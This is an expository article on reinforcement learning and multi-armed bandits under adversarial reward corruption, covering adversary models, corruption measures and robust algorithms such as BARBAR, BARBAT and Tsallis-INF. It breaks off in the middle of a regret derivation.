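# Reinforcement learning under adversarial corruption by adaptive adversaries

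## Learning from rewards that may be falsified

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error. The program, called the learner, takes an action, observes a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices accordingly. Most of the theory assumes that the observed rewards are genuine and vary by chance, so that enough repetition averages the variation away. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) dropped that assumption for the simplest problem of this kind, the bandit. They asked how much the learner loses when an adversary with a limited budget falsifies some of the rewards before the learner sees them.

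The leading example is click fraud. An advertising platform chooses which ad to show on each page and earns money when a visitor clicks. It has to learn each ad's click rate from the clicks it observes. An advertiser can send bots that search for the terms that bring up a rival's ad and then leave without clicking. The rival's ad then looks unpopular, so the platform shows it less and shows the advertiser's own ad instead. Most of the traffic is still genuine, so the platform wants a method that exploits the regularity of genuine visitors' behavior and loses little to the bots.

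### Bandits, gaps and regret

A bandit problem has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, whose mean the learner does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each round is a new patient.

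The learner gets information about an arm only by playing it, so it has to explore by playing arms that do not currently look best. The gap of an arm, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, which is the average reward lost each time the learner plays that arm. Regret is the sum of these losses over T rounds, or equivalently the average total reward from always playing the best arm minus the average total reward from the arms the learner played. To bound regret, it is therefore enough to count how often the learner plays each inferior arm, multiply each count by the arm's gap, and add the results.

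The following example is used throughout. A learner chooses among ten arms for T = 1,000,000 rounds, and every reward is 0 or 1. The arms could be ten ads, though real click rates are far lower than the means used here. One arm has mean 0.6 and the other nine have mean 0.5, so each inferior arm has a gap of 0.1. A learner that never chose the best arm would have an expected regret of 100,000, the largest possible, and one that chose at random in every round would have 90,000.

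In a bandit, the learner's action doesn't affect the situation it meets next. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states, so an action yields a reward and also moves the process to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In an episodic MDP, the learner plays T episodes of H steps each, starting afresh after each episode. A site that picks ten pages in succession for each visitor faces an episodic MDP with H = 10. The learner must find a good policy, a rule that gives an action for every state and step, and both regret and gap compare policies instead of arms. The bandit is the special case H = 1. As *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, that case is easier under corruption too, because there are no transitions to falsify. Most of the ideas already appear in the bandit, which needs far less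 notation.

### How three standard learners choose

The first two classical methods use confidence intervals. After n pulls of an arm, the average observed reward is probably close to the true mean, and the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the interval around that average a radius of √(2 log T / n). With probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's true mean lies inside its interval in every round. In the ten-arm example, log T is about 13.8, so the radius is 0.53 after 100 pulls and 0.053 after 10,000.

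Arm elimination plays all remaining arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. An arm with gap Δ remains until the radius shrinks to the order of Δ, which takes about (log T)/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes regret of order (log T)/Δ. In the example, the algorithm drops each inferior arm after roughly 11,000 pulls of that arm, when the two radii sum to 0.1, and the nine inferior arms together add about 10,000 to the regret.

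UCB, short for upper confidence bound, never eliminates an arm. In each round it adds the confidence radius to each arm's average and plays the arm with the highest sum. An arm can have the highest sum because its average is high or because it has had few pulls, so the same formula also handles exploration. Regret is again of order log T/Δ per arm. In the example, as long as every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean, no inferior arm gets more than about 11,050 pulls, and total regret stays just under 10,000. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound, reproduced by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, which shows that growth with log T is unavoidable for any learner whose regret stays small on all bandits with 0/1 rewards. For the ten arms, the bound is about 44 log T, or about 600 at a million rounds. It holds strictly only as T grows without limit, but it suggests that regret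 in the simple versions of both methods grows at the best possible rate, with much larger constants than necessary.

EXP3 ("exponential weights for exploration and exploitation") was designed for a harsher model, in which an opponent may set the rewards to any values. Any learner without randomness fails in this model, because the opponent can predict its next arm, make that arm fail and make another succeed. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a case in which, in every round, the learner's arm fails and either arm 1 or arm 2 succeeds. One of those two arms must succeed in at least half of the T rounds, so regret is at least T/2. EXP3 therefore draws its arm at random, from probabilities that it updates after each round. Because it sees the result of only the arm it draws, it estimates losses by importance weighting, which divides the observed loss (one minus the reward) by the probability of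 drawing that arm and enters zero for all the others. If an arm has probability 0.1, its loss is counted a tenth of the time at ten times the size, so the estimate is right on average. EXP3 then makes each arm's probability proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated loss), where η sets the speed of learning.

With the right η, EXP3's regret is at most √(2KT ln K), whatever the rewards. For ten arms and a million rounds that is about 6,800, which is less than the 10,000 of the other two. The order reverses with time, though. At a hundred million rounds the EXP3 bound is ten times as large, while 10,000 has become about 13,300. *PAC-Bayes-Bernstein Inequality for Martingales and its Application to Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) reports the same pattern in simulation, with two arms of means 0.5 and 0.6: EXP3 matched or beat UCB in the short run and fell behind in the long run. What EXP3 gives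 up is the logarithm. It has no use for the fact that the rewards come from fixed distributions, and its guarantee is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, even on the easiest bandit. (Elimination and UCB also have a bound of order √(KT log T) that does not involve the gap, and no learner can guarantee less than order √(KT) on all bandits at once.)

### A small attack early on

In each round, the arms' rewards arise as before, but the adversary may then replace them with other values between 0 and 1. The learner sees the resulting value for the arm it chose. The size of the change counts against the adversary's budget. It matters a great deal whether the adversary sees the learner's choice before changing the rewards, except for plain elimination, which rotates through the arms in a predictable order.

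Lykouris and colleagues observe that corruption in the first O(log T) steps is enough to make plain elimination discard the best arm. In the ten-arm example, the adversary picks one inferior arm as a decoy. It reports a reward of 0 whenever the best arm is pulled and 1 whenever the decoy is pulled. The two averages are then 0 and 1, so the intervals separate once the two radii add up to less than 1, which happens after 8 log T, or 111, pulls of each arm. About 67 of the best arm's 111 rewards were originally 1, and about 56 of the decoy's were originally 0, so the adversary has altered about 122 rewards in the first 1,110 rounds by the time the algorithm eliminates the best arm. Every arm that is left has mean 0.5, so regret ends at about 99,990 out of a possible 100,000, even though the remaining 998,890 rounds are uncorrupted.

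The method cannot recover, because it never plays the discarded arm again and so never collects the data that would expose the mistake. The adversary does not need to corrupt any more rewards. The mistake happens because the radius accounts only for chance. After 111 pulls, chance alone would almost never produce averages of 0 and 1 from these arms, so the elimination rule discards an arm, which would be correct if the data were genuine.

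UCB does slightly worse, even though it keeps every arm available. Suppose the adversary reports 0 whenever UCB plays the best arm and leaves all other rewards unchanged. After 111 such pulls, the adversary has suppressed about 67 clicks and the best arm's upper bound has fallen below 0.5. The other nine arms have a true mean of 0.5, so their upper bounds stay above 0.5 as long as their confidence intervals hold. UCB plays the arm with the highest upper bound, so it never plays the best arm again.

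EXP3 is not vulnerable to this, as Lykouris and colleagues note. Its weights change slowly. With the η that suits the example, one failure at the start lowers an arm's weight by about 0.7 per cent. Its guarantee also holds for arbitrary rewards, including falsified ones, if the adversary fixes each round's rewards before the learner draws an arm. But the guarantee applies to the rewards after falsification, which may not be the ones that matter.

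### Which rewards count

Regret on corrupted rewards compares the learner with the best arm using the values as altered by the adversary, while regret on clean rewards uses the values from before the alteration. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, bases the choice on what the adversary alters. Corrupted rewards are the right measure if it alters the outcomes themselves, because the learner then receives the altered rewards, and clean rewards are right if it alters only what the learner sees. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) argue in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that click fraud is of the second kind, since the platform wants to do well with real visitors, not bots. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, also define regret on the clean rewards.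 From here on, "regret" means clean regret unless stated otherwise.

Regret on corrupted rewards and regret on clean rewards are close when corruption is small. Let C∞ be the sum over rounds of the largest change made to any arm's reward. Corruption shifts the learner's total reward and the best arm's total by at most C∞ each, so the two regrets differ by at most 2C∞, the figure that Ito gives. (The bound of C∞ that Lykouris and colleagues give applies only to the learner's total.) In the example, a corruption of 122 raises EXP3's guarantee from 6,800 on corrupted rewards to a little over 7,000 on clean ones, while plain elimination lost nearly 100,000 under the same corruption.

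When corruption is heavy, what one can guarantee depends on whether regret is measured on clean or corrupted rewards. Gupta and colleagues describe two arms that always pay 1 and 0, and an adversary that swaps the two rewards with probability one half in every round. The arms then look identical, and no learner can do better than guessing. On clean rewards, the learner loses an average of half a point per round, or T/2 in total, which is also the expected corruption. On corrupted rewards, its regret is about zero, because the half point per round it loses to the better arm in rounds without a swap is offset by the half point it gains in rounds with one. EXP3's √T guarantee covers regret on corrupted rewards, so it holds here but is of no use to the platform. If the adversary swaps rewards this way only in the first 2C∞ rounds, the same argument shows that no learner can avoid clean regret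 of order C∞, even if it knows C∞ in advance.

Whether regret is measured on the corrupted or the clean losses matters when reading bounds that seem to grow more slowly than the amount of corruption. For a related problem, in which the learner sees the losses of all actions after each round, Ito proves that regret on the corrupted losses need grow only with the square root of C∞. The guarantee for clean losses grows in proportion to C∞, which Ito notes is tight. Both results are correct and apply to the same algorithm, so the smaller bound does not indicate a more robust method.

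A second distinction is between realised regret and pseudo-regret. Realised regret compares the learner's actual total reward with that of the arm whose rewards happened to add up to the most. Pseudo-regret compares expected totals, so the competitor is the arm that is best on average. Pseudo-regret is never larger than the expectation of realised regret, and theorists prefer it because chance alone makes totals fluctuate by about √T, which would obscure a regret of order log T. In the ten-arm example the difference is slight. Over a million rounds, luck will not bring an arm of mean 0.5 ahead of one with mean 0.6, and on a regret of 10,000 the two measures differ by a few hundred at most. Gupta and colleagues show more generally that a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret carries over to realised regret with an extra logarithmic factor. The terminology varies between sources. *Introduction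 to Multi-Armed Bandits* uses "realized regret" for the sum of the gaps of the arms played, which Gupta and colleagues call pseudo-regret, while Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi reserve "pseudo-regret" for the expectation of that sum.

Lykouris and colleagues object to pseudo-regret because runs with large regret can cancel against runs in which the learner happens to beat the best fixed arm. This cannot happen when regret is the sum of gaps between clean means, since that sum is never negative. An average can still hide rare, very large losses, though, and an expected regret of 1,000 is compatible with a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi raise another difficulty, which concerns adversaries that react to the learner. If the learner had played a single arm throughout, such an adversary would have set different rewards, so regret compares the learner with a total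 that nobody would have earned. Clean means avoid this problem because they do not depend on the adversary's reactions, just as an ad's true click rate does not depend on what bots would have done.

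## What the adversary sees before it corrupts, and how corruption is counted

The attacks on elimination and UCB needed little corruption because they falsified only the rewards of arms that the learner was playing at that moment. To do this, the adversary must know which arm the learner has just played or is about to play. The amount of corruption an attack needs therefore depends on what the adversary knows when it falsifies a reward. It also depends on how corruption is counted, because a change prepared for an arm that the learner then does not play may or may not count against the budget.

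### One round against each adversary

Before the first round, an oblivious adversary decides what changes to make for every arm in every round. It may know the learner's algorithm and the arms' distributions, but it cannot adjust its changes in response to what the learner does.

A weak adversary decides round by round. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, a round goes as follows:

1. The learner sets a probability for each arm, using what it has observed so far.
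2. Every arm produces its genuine reward for the round.
3. The adversary knows the probabilities, the earlier rounds and all the genuine rewards of this round. It decides what reward each arm will show.
4. The learner draws an arm and sees the reward that the adversary set for it.

A strong adversary acts after the draw. Wang and colleagues give this order:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. That arm produces its genuine reward.
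3. The adversary sees the arm and the reward, and decides what reward to report.
4. The learner sees only the reported reward.

Click fraud can take either form. An advertiser who uses bots must send each one before the platform picks an ad. The advertiser can program the bot with a response to every possible ad, but the visit achieves nothing if the platform doesn't show the rival's ad. Malware in real visitors' browsers could wait until the rival's ad appears and then block the click, which would make its author a strong adversary.

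### Decision processes leave more moments to intervene

In an episodic MDP, the adversary can corrupt both the rewards and the transitions between states. How much it knows depends on when it must commit to the corruption.

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an adversary that commits before the episode. The learner first announces a probability distribution over ordinary policies. The adversary sees this distribution and the history of earlier episodes, and may then replace the whole process for that episode with new rewards and transition probabilities. The learner draws the policy it will follow only after the adversary has committed.

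An adversary that sees the drawn policy knows what the learner will do in every state, but not which states the learner will reach, because the transitions are random. On the site that picks ten pages for each visitor, suppose one visitor in fifty reaches the checkout page. An adversary that wants to falsify the result of an offer on that page must decide at the start of the episode, when the visitor has a one-in-fifty chance of reaching it.

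In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the adversary sees the current state, the learner's action, the true reward and the true next state at every step before deciding what to corrupt. It can then replace the reward with any number and the next state with any other state. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adversary that must commit to its corruptions at the start of an episode cannot react during it, so the learner can mislead it by randomising.

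### The same adversaries under different names

The terms "weak" and "strong" follow *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026). Other papers use different terms, and sometimes the same term for a different adversary. Wang and colleagues use "weak" to mean oblivious, so a method that resists their weak adversaries may fail against one that Liu and colleagues would also call weak. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* calls an adversary "non-cheated" if it commits before it sees the drawn policy. A "cheated" adversary may see only that policy, or may see every state and action as they occur.

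"Adaptive" is the most confusing term because it means only that the adversary reacts to something. In Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an adaptive adversary reacts to earlier rounds. In Lykouris and colleagues' work, it also knows the current round's uncorrupted rewards and the learner's probabilities, but not the arm drawn. Zhang and colleagues use the word for an adversary that has seen the current action.

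| Source | Decides everything in advance | Knows the past but not the present choice | Knows the present choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues; Di and Gu | – | weak | strong |
| Wang and colleagues | weak | medium, or adaptive-online | strong, or adaptive-offline |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | – | non-cheated | cheated |
| Lykouris and colleagues; Wei and colleagues | – | adaptive | – |
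| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | adaptive |

Reacting to the past and seeing the learner's current action need separate names because both occur in the same round of Di and Gu's model. An adaptive adversary sets the genuine rewards from the history, while the learner independently draws its action. A strong adversary then sees the action and falsifies the observation. This falsification cannot be treated as part of the choice of genuine rewards, since it depends on an action that the learner had not yet drawn when the adaptive adversary set them.

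### Measuring the same corruption in several ways

This example has two arms, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. In each of five rounds, the adversary prepares a change for each arm. The table gives the size of each change.

| Round | Arm drawn | Change to A | Change to B | Change to the drawn arm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
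| 3 | B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | C = 1.7 | C∞ = 3.0 |

C is the sum of the changes to the arms that the learner drew, here 1.7. C∞, which sums the largest change in each round, is 3.0. Most of the difference comes from round 2, when the adversary prepared to wipe out a reward from A but the learner drew B. That change adds 1 to C∞ and nothing to C.

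A cruder method counts corrupted rounds or episodes. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count every episode in which the adversary changed the process, whether or not the learner encountered the change. By that rule, four of the five rounds are corrupt. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the adversary to a fraction ε of all episodes. Their adversary replaces only outcomes that have occurred, so round 2 would not count, and the sequence is allowed if ε is at least 0.6. For a fixed ε, the number of corrupt episodes allowed grows in proportion to the total number of episodes, so this model requires a different kind of guarantee.

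A count ignores the size of each change. An adversary that shifts one arm's reward by 0.001 in each of a million rounds has C∞ = 1,000 but a count of 1,000,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C∞ never exceeds the number of corrupted rounds, so a bandit guarantee in terms of C∞ also gives one in terms of the count. This bound on C∞ fails if the adversary may report any number, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues, because a single falsified reward can then be arbitrarily large.

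The sources also differ on whether the adversary alters the realized reward or the mean of the distribution it is drawn from. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average corruption per round is the same either way. Lowering an arm's mean from 0.6 to 0.4 is a change of 0.2 in every round. Turning a third of the arm's successes into failures has the same effect, and it changes the reward by 1 in a fifth of the rounds, which also averages 0.2 per round.

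*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* measures corruption of rewards and transitions separately, as C^r and C^p. At each step of an episode, C^r counts the largest change to the reward over all states and actions. C^p counts the largest change to the transition probabilities, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes over all possible next states. Both are summed over steps and episodes. Suppose that each round in the table is the first step of a two-step episode and that the entries are changes to mean rewards. In episode 1 the adversary also changes where A leads, so that the probabilities of two pages go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. If it changes nothing else, C^r is 3.0 and C^p is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

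The two quantities are not interchangeable, because a false transition can affect every reward that follows. The change in episode 1 moves 0.4 of the probability from one page to the other. If nine steps remained, each worth up to 1, the pages could differ in value by up to 9, and the change could lower the expected reward by 3.6. A change of 0.8 to a single reward can lower the expected reward by at most 0.8.

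Wei and colleagues combine the two kinds of corruption in one figure per episode. They scale rewards so that an episode pays at most 1 in total. They then find the largest change the adversary can have made, at any state and action, to the sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state, where the states may have any values between 0 and 1. The episode's corruption is H times this change, and no policy's expected reward can have moved by more than that. Their paper also uses the symbol C^r, but for the square root of the product of T and the sum of each round's squared corruption, rather than for reward corruption. If the adversary makes one change of size 1 in a million rounds, the plain sum of corruption is 1 and this C^r is 1,000. The two are equal if every round has the same corruption.

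Any of these totals is random when the adversary reacts to the learner, because the same adversary may corrupt heavily in one run and hardly at all in another. Lykouris and colleagues therefore define a budget as a limit that holds in every possible run, not just on average.

### Why C ≤ C∞ does not settle which guarantee is better

Liu and colleagues show that weak and strong adversaries can be distinguished entirely by how corruption is measured. A strong adversary chooses its corruption after seeing the history and the learner's action. It could instead list, before the action is drawn, the corruption it would apply to each possible action, then apply the one listed for the action the learner takes. The learner would observe the same thing either way. C adds up the sizes of the corruptions actually applied. A weak adversary must commit to a level of corruption that covers every possible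 action, and C∞ adds up those levels. One can therefore model both adversaries as making such a list before the draw, with the budget limiting C for the strong adversary and C∞ for the weak one.

C can never exceed C∞, since the change to the drawn arm is at most the largest change to any arm. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the two models look more alike than they are. In the ten-arm example, suppose a learner draws all arms with equal probability and an adversary wants to hide every success of the best arm from it. A weak adversary has to erase all of that arm's successes, about 600,000 in a million rounds, so C∞ is about 600,000. The learner draws the best arm in only a tenth of the rounds, so C is about 60,000. A limit of 60,000 on C permits this attack, but the same limit on C∞ rules it out. A guarantee in terms of C therefore covers more adversaries than one with the same formula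 in terms of C∞.

The regret bounds in C and C∞ usually differ, however. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d known numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner must discover. For this problem, Liu and colleagues give regret bounds of order d√T + dC and d√T + √d·C∞, up to logarithms, and neither can be improved in its own measure. Any bound in C also holds with C∞ in its place, but here that substitution gives a corruption term of dC∞, which is √d times as large as the one in the direct bound.

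Which bound is smaller depends on how much of the planned corruption reaches the learner. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the corruption terms for d = 100 are 100·C and 10·C∞. If C is 50 and C∞ is 200, the terms are 5,000 and 2,000, so the bound in C∞ is smaller. If C is still 50 but C∞ is 2,000, a smaller share of the planned corruption reaches the learner. The C∞ term is then 20,000, and the bound in C is smaller.

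### A predictable learner gives the weak adversary the same power

A deterministic learner's next action depends only on its algorithm and past observations, so a weak adversary that knows both can compute the action before committing to a corruption. Against UCB, for example, the adversary can calculate each arm's upper confidence bound, see that the best arm is next, and plan a reward of 0 for that arm alone. It can therefore attack UCB with the same amount of corruption as a strong adversary.

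Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic learner can achieve the √d·C∞ term in linear bandits. They start with an adversary known to force regret of order d√T + dC on any learner. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can be modified so that before each round it computes the learner's next action and cancels all planned changes to other actions. The learner's observations stay the same, so its actions and regret do too. The only change left in each round is to the action played, so C∞ equals C and regret is of order d√T + dC∞.

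The argument depends on the adversary observing the run as it unfolds. An oblivious adversary knows UCB's rule but not the random rewards on which UCB's choices depend, so it cannot predict those choices far ahead. Plain elimination is easier to predict because it pulls arms in a fixed rotation.

The distinction also remains in an MDP with a deterministic policy, because the policy reveals the action in each state but not which states the learner will reach. In the checkout example, an adversary that must commit before the episode has to prepare its change for every visitor, and each prepared change adds to a total that sums the largest changes. An adversary that acts at each step makes the change only for the one visitor in fifty who reaches the state it targets.

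A bandit learner can make its actions unpredictable without changing how often it plays each one on average. Earlier elimination methods for linear bandits prescribe how many times to play each action in a phase, and Liu and colleagues note that these methods are subject to the lower bound if they are run deterministically. Their method instead draws each round's action at random, with probabilities that stay fixed throughout the phase. An adversary that knows these probabilities still doesn't know which action comes next, and with this change the method achieves the √d·C∞ term.

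## How hidden random choices protect a learner

A weak adversary uses part of its budget on changes that the learner never sees, and the learner can increase that part by choosing at random. Suppose the learner runs a procedure, such as arm elimination, in each round with probability 1/100. Any change the adversary has prepared for the arm that the procedure would play next then has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the procedure, so over the whole game the procedure receives at most C∞/100 in expectation. More generally, a procedure that runs with probability p in each round receives at most pC∞ in expectation.

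Because a low average does not rule out an unlucky run, Lykouris and colleagues also prove that if p = 1/C∞, the procedure receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 corruption with probability at least 1 − δ. For C∞ = 100, the average is at most 1 and the chance of receiving more than 10 is below one in a thousand. The proof goes round by round because the adversary reacts to earlier draws, which makes the rounds dependent. Given everything that happened before a round, the expected corruption the procedure receives in that round is p times the change the adversary prepared for the procedure's next arm. This step requires the draw to be hidden, since an adversary that saw it could save its budget for the rounds in which the procedure runs.

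### A race between fast and slow layers

Sampling makes elimination robust but leaves most rounds unused. For a known C∞, Lykouris and colleagues use the other rounds to run a second, ordinary copy of elimination. If there is no corruption, this fast copy finds the best arm quickly. The slow, sampled copy runs in each round with probability 1/C∞ and is more reliable, so whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy drops that arm too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy still keeps.

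A learner that does not know C∞ cannot set the slow copy's probability. It runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, which comes to 20 for a million rounds. Each layer keeps its own averages, pull counts and list of remaining arms. A round of this multi-layer race goes as follows:

1. The learner draws layer ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. The small probability left over goes to layer 1.
2. It plays the remaining arm that this layer has pulled least often. Only this layer records the reward.
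3. If one arm's confidence interval now lies below another's, the layer drops the lower arm, and every faster layer drops it as well.

The third step, global elimination, works in only one direction, so a mistake in a fast layer never spreads to a slower one.

In the ten-arm example, corruption of C∞ = 122 ruined plain elimination. Layer 7 runs in one round out of 128, so it receives less than 1 unit of that corruption on average and, with high probability, no more than order log T. Each layer's confidence radius includes an extra term of order (log T)/n, which covers the most that this much corruption can shift an average of n rewards. Layer 7 therefore keeps the best arm with high probability, and so do the slower layers. The same argument works for any C∞, starting from layer log₂ C∞. Faster layers may wrongly drop the best arm and keep playing inferior ones, but only until layer log₂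 C∞ has dropped those inferior arms.

The wait can be long. Layer log₂ C∞ drops an inferior arm after order (log T)/Δ² pulls of its own. It gets a turn only about once in C∞ rounds, and it may need K turns to come round to that arm. For each of its pulls, the faster layers may therefore play the arm about KC∞ times. Up to constants, and writing log T for slightly larger logarithms, each inferior arm adds

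(KC∞ + 1)(log T)²/Δ

to the regret. Corruption is multiplicative in this bound. Even without corruption, regret is a factor of log T above that of plain elimination, because the learner pays for exploration in every layer. Lykouris and colleagues also show that an arm's contribution depends only on the corruption prepared for that arm and for the best arm, so corrupting the other eight arms in the example would not increase it.

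In the ten-arm example, the guarantee gives no useful bound at a million rounds. Layer 7 needs at least 11,000 pulls of each arm to distinguish means of 0.5 and 0.6. That is 110,000 pulls in total, which take about 14 million rounds.

The arms within each layer follow a rotation that the adversary can predict, but it cannot predict which layer will run. The proof relies on this unpredictability only to limit the corruption that enters layer log₂ C∞.

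### BARBAR gives every arm another chance

Gupta and colleagues made the corruption term additive with BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". BARBAR never eliminates an arm. It divides the game into epochs of increasing length and starts each one with an estimate of every arm's gap. It plans to pull each arm λ/(estimated gap)² times, where λ is a constant multiple of a logarithm. In every round, it draws an arm with probability proportional to that arm's planned pulls. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.5 gets 1/25 as many planned pulls as one with an estimated gap of 0.1.

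At the end of epoch m, BARBAR computes new gaps using only that epoch's rewards. It divides each arm's total reward by the arm's planned number of pulls to get an average. It then subtracts a safety margin of one sixteenth of the arm's previous estimated gap from each average, and takes the highest result as its estimate of the best mean. An arm's new gap is this estimate minus the arm's average, but never less than 2^−m. This floor limits how many pulls any arm can get in the next epoch, and the limit quadruples each epoch.

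The random draw protects rarely played arms as well as frequently played ones. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds and the adversary prepares changes to one arm that add up to 1,000. If BARBAR plans 500 pulls of that arm, about 5 of the 1,000 reaches the learner, which moves the arm's average by 5/500 = 0.01. If it plans 50,000 pulls, about 500 reaches the learner and the average moves by the same amount. This shift is about the epoch's corruption divided by its length. Gupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shift is at most twice that, apart from ordinary chance variation. Their proof needs the draw to be hidden because it treats the change prepared for each round as fixed before the learner draws the arm.

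Early corruption can still make BARBAR play inferior arms too often in the next epoch. But the epoch after that uses fresh averages, so the old error affects it only through the safety margin. The proof shows that the error's influence shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch. Since the limit on an arm's pulls grows by a factor of four, the extra regret from the old error halves each time. Over all epochs, this regret adds up to a constant times the original corruption for each arm, so the K arms together add order KC∞.

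When corruption is small compared with an arm's gap, the estimated gap stays within a constant factor of the true one or close to the epoch's floor, and the arm adds about λ/Δ per epoch. There are at most log₂ T epochs. The expected regret is therefore of order

KC∞ + the sum over inferior arms of (log KT)²/Δ,

where C∞ stands for its expected value if the adversary's spending varies between runs. One of the two logarithms comes from the number of epochs. The other comes from λ, because the failure probability has to be as small as 1/T for a bound on the average.

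These guarantees also matter mainly for very long games. Gupta and colleagues set λ to 1,024 times a logarithm, which is about 21,700 in the ten-arm example if the failure probability is one in a million. The first two epochs then fill all million rounds. The true gaps of 0.1 are below the floor of 0.5 that applies after the first epoch, so BARBAR pulls all ten arms equally often, and its regret is about 90,000, the same as if it chose at random.

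BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in the corruption term of its regret bound. Gupta and colleagues describe a bandit in which the best arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. The adversary makes the best arm pay 0 throughout one late epoch. All arms then look alike, so in the next epoch BARBAR pulls each one the maximum number of times, a number of the same order as the corruption. Each of the K − 1 inferior arms adds regret of that order. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* extends BARBAR's sampling to MDPs, for an adversary that commits before the learner draws its policy.

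### Removing the factor K

In the attack on BARBAR, corruption in one epoch makes the next epoch K times as long as it would have been. Gupta and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the smallest gap can avoid this by giving most pulls to the previous epoch's winner. They left open whether a learner without this knowledge could also avoid the factor K.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) presents BARBAT, which fixes the length of every epoch in advance. Each arm other than the previous epoch's winner gets about λ/(estimated gap)² pulls, and the winner gets the rest. Corruption can therefore change how the learner divides an epoch among the arms, but it cannot lengthen the epoch.

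Giving one arm so many pulls is risky because the winner may be an inferior arm. But to make an arm with gap Δ win an epoch of N rounds, the adversary must use about ΔN of corruption. The next epoch has at most about 4.7N rounds, so playing the false winner throughout adds at most about 4.7ΔN of regret, a constant multiple of the corruption used. Only one arm can win an epoch, so this regret is not multiplied by K. Chance can also produce a false winner, so BARBAT requires higher confidence in later epochs, where a mistake would add more regret.

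BARBAT's expected regret is of order C∞ plus the sum of (log T)(log KT)/Δₖ over the inferior arms, where Δₖ is the gap of arm k, plus a term of order K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ that does not grow with T, where Δ is the smallest gap. BARBAT does not require T as an input. Hu and Chen report that concurrent work by Ghaffari and colleagues also fixed the epoch lengths. That work used the same failure probability in every epoch and obtained a bound of C∞ + K(log T)²/Δ, which is weaker when most arms have gaps much larger than Δ.

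The analysis of BARBAT, like that of BARBAR, uses the hidden draw to show that corruption shifts every arm's average by about the total corruption in the epoch divided by the epoch's length. BARBAT also shares BARBAR's slow start, and with the paper's constants it would play the ten arms equally often for the whole million rounds.

### Tsallis-INF keeps the logarithm and the worst-case guarantee

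To bring EXP3's regret on easy bandits down to order log T without losing its worst-case guarantee, Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, replaced its exponential rule for turning estimated losses into probabilities. An arm's probability now falls with the inverse square of its estimated loss, shifted by an amount x:

wᵢ = 4 / (η(Lᵢ − x))²,

where Lᵢ is the arm's total estimated loss, η is a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, and the learner chooses x so that the probabilities add up to 1.

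After t rounds, an inferior arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δt, so the learner picks that arm with probability of order 1/(Δ²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to order (log T)/Δ² pulls, as many as elimination would make. In the ten-arm example, ignoring random variation in the losses, the probability of picking each inferior arm is about 1 in 4,000 after 100,000 rounds. The learner never stops exploring, and it does not need T or C∞ as an input.

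Tsallis-INF estimates losses by importance weighting, as EXP3 does. These estimates are correct on average only if the loss does not depend on the learner's random draw, so the proof needs the draw to be hidden when the loss is set. They estimate the corrupted losses, not the clean ones, and the proof first bounds regret on the corrupted losses too.

The step from there to clean regret explains the form of the bound. Let R be the expected regret on corrupted losses, G the expected clean regret, and L the sum of (log T)/Δ over the inferior arms. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the analysis gives

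R ≤ aG + L/a for any a between 0 and 1.

The two regrets differ by at most 2C∞, so substituting R + 2C∞ for G gives

R ≤ aR + 2aC∞ + L/a.

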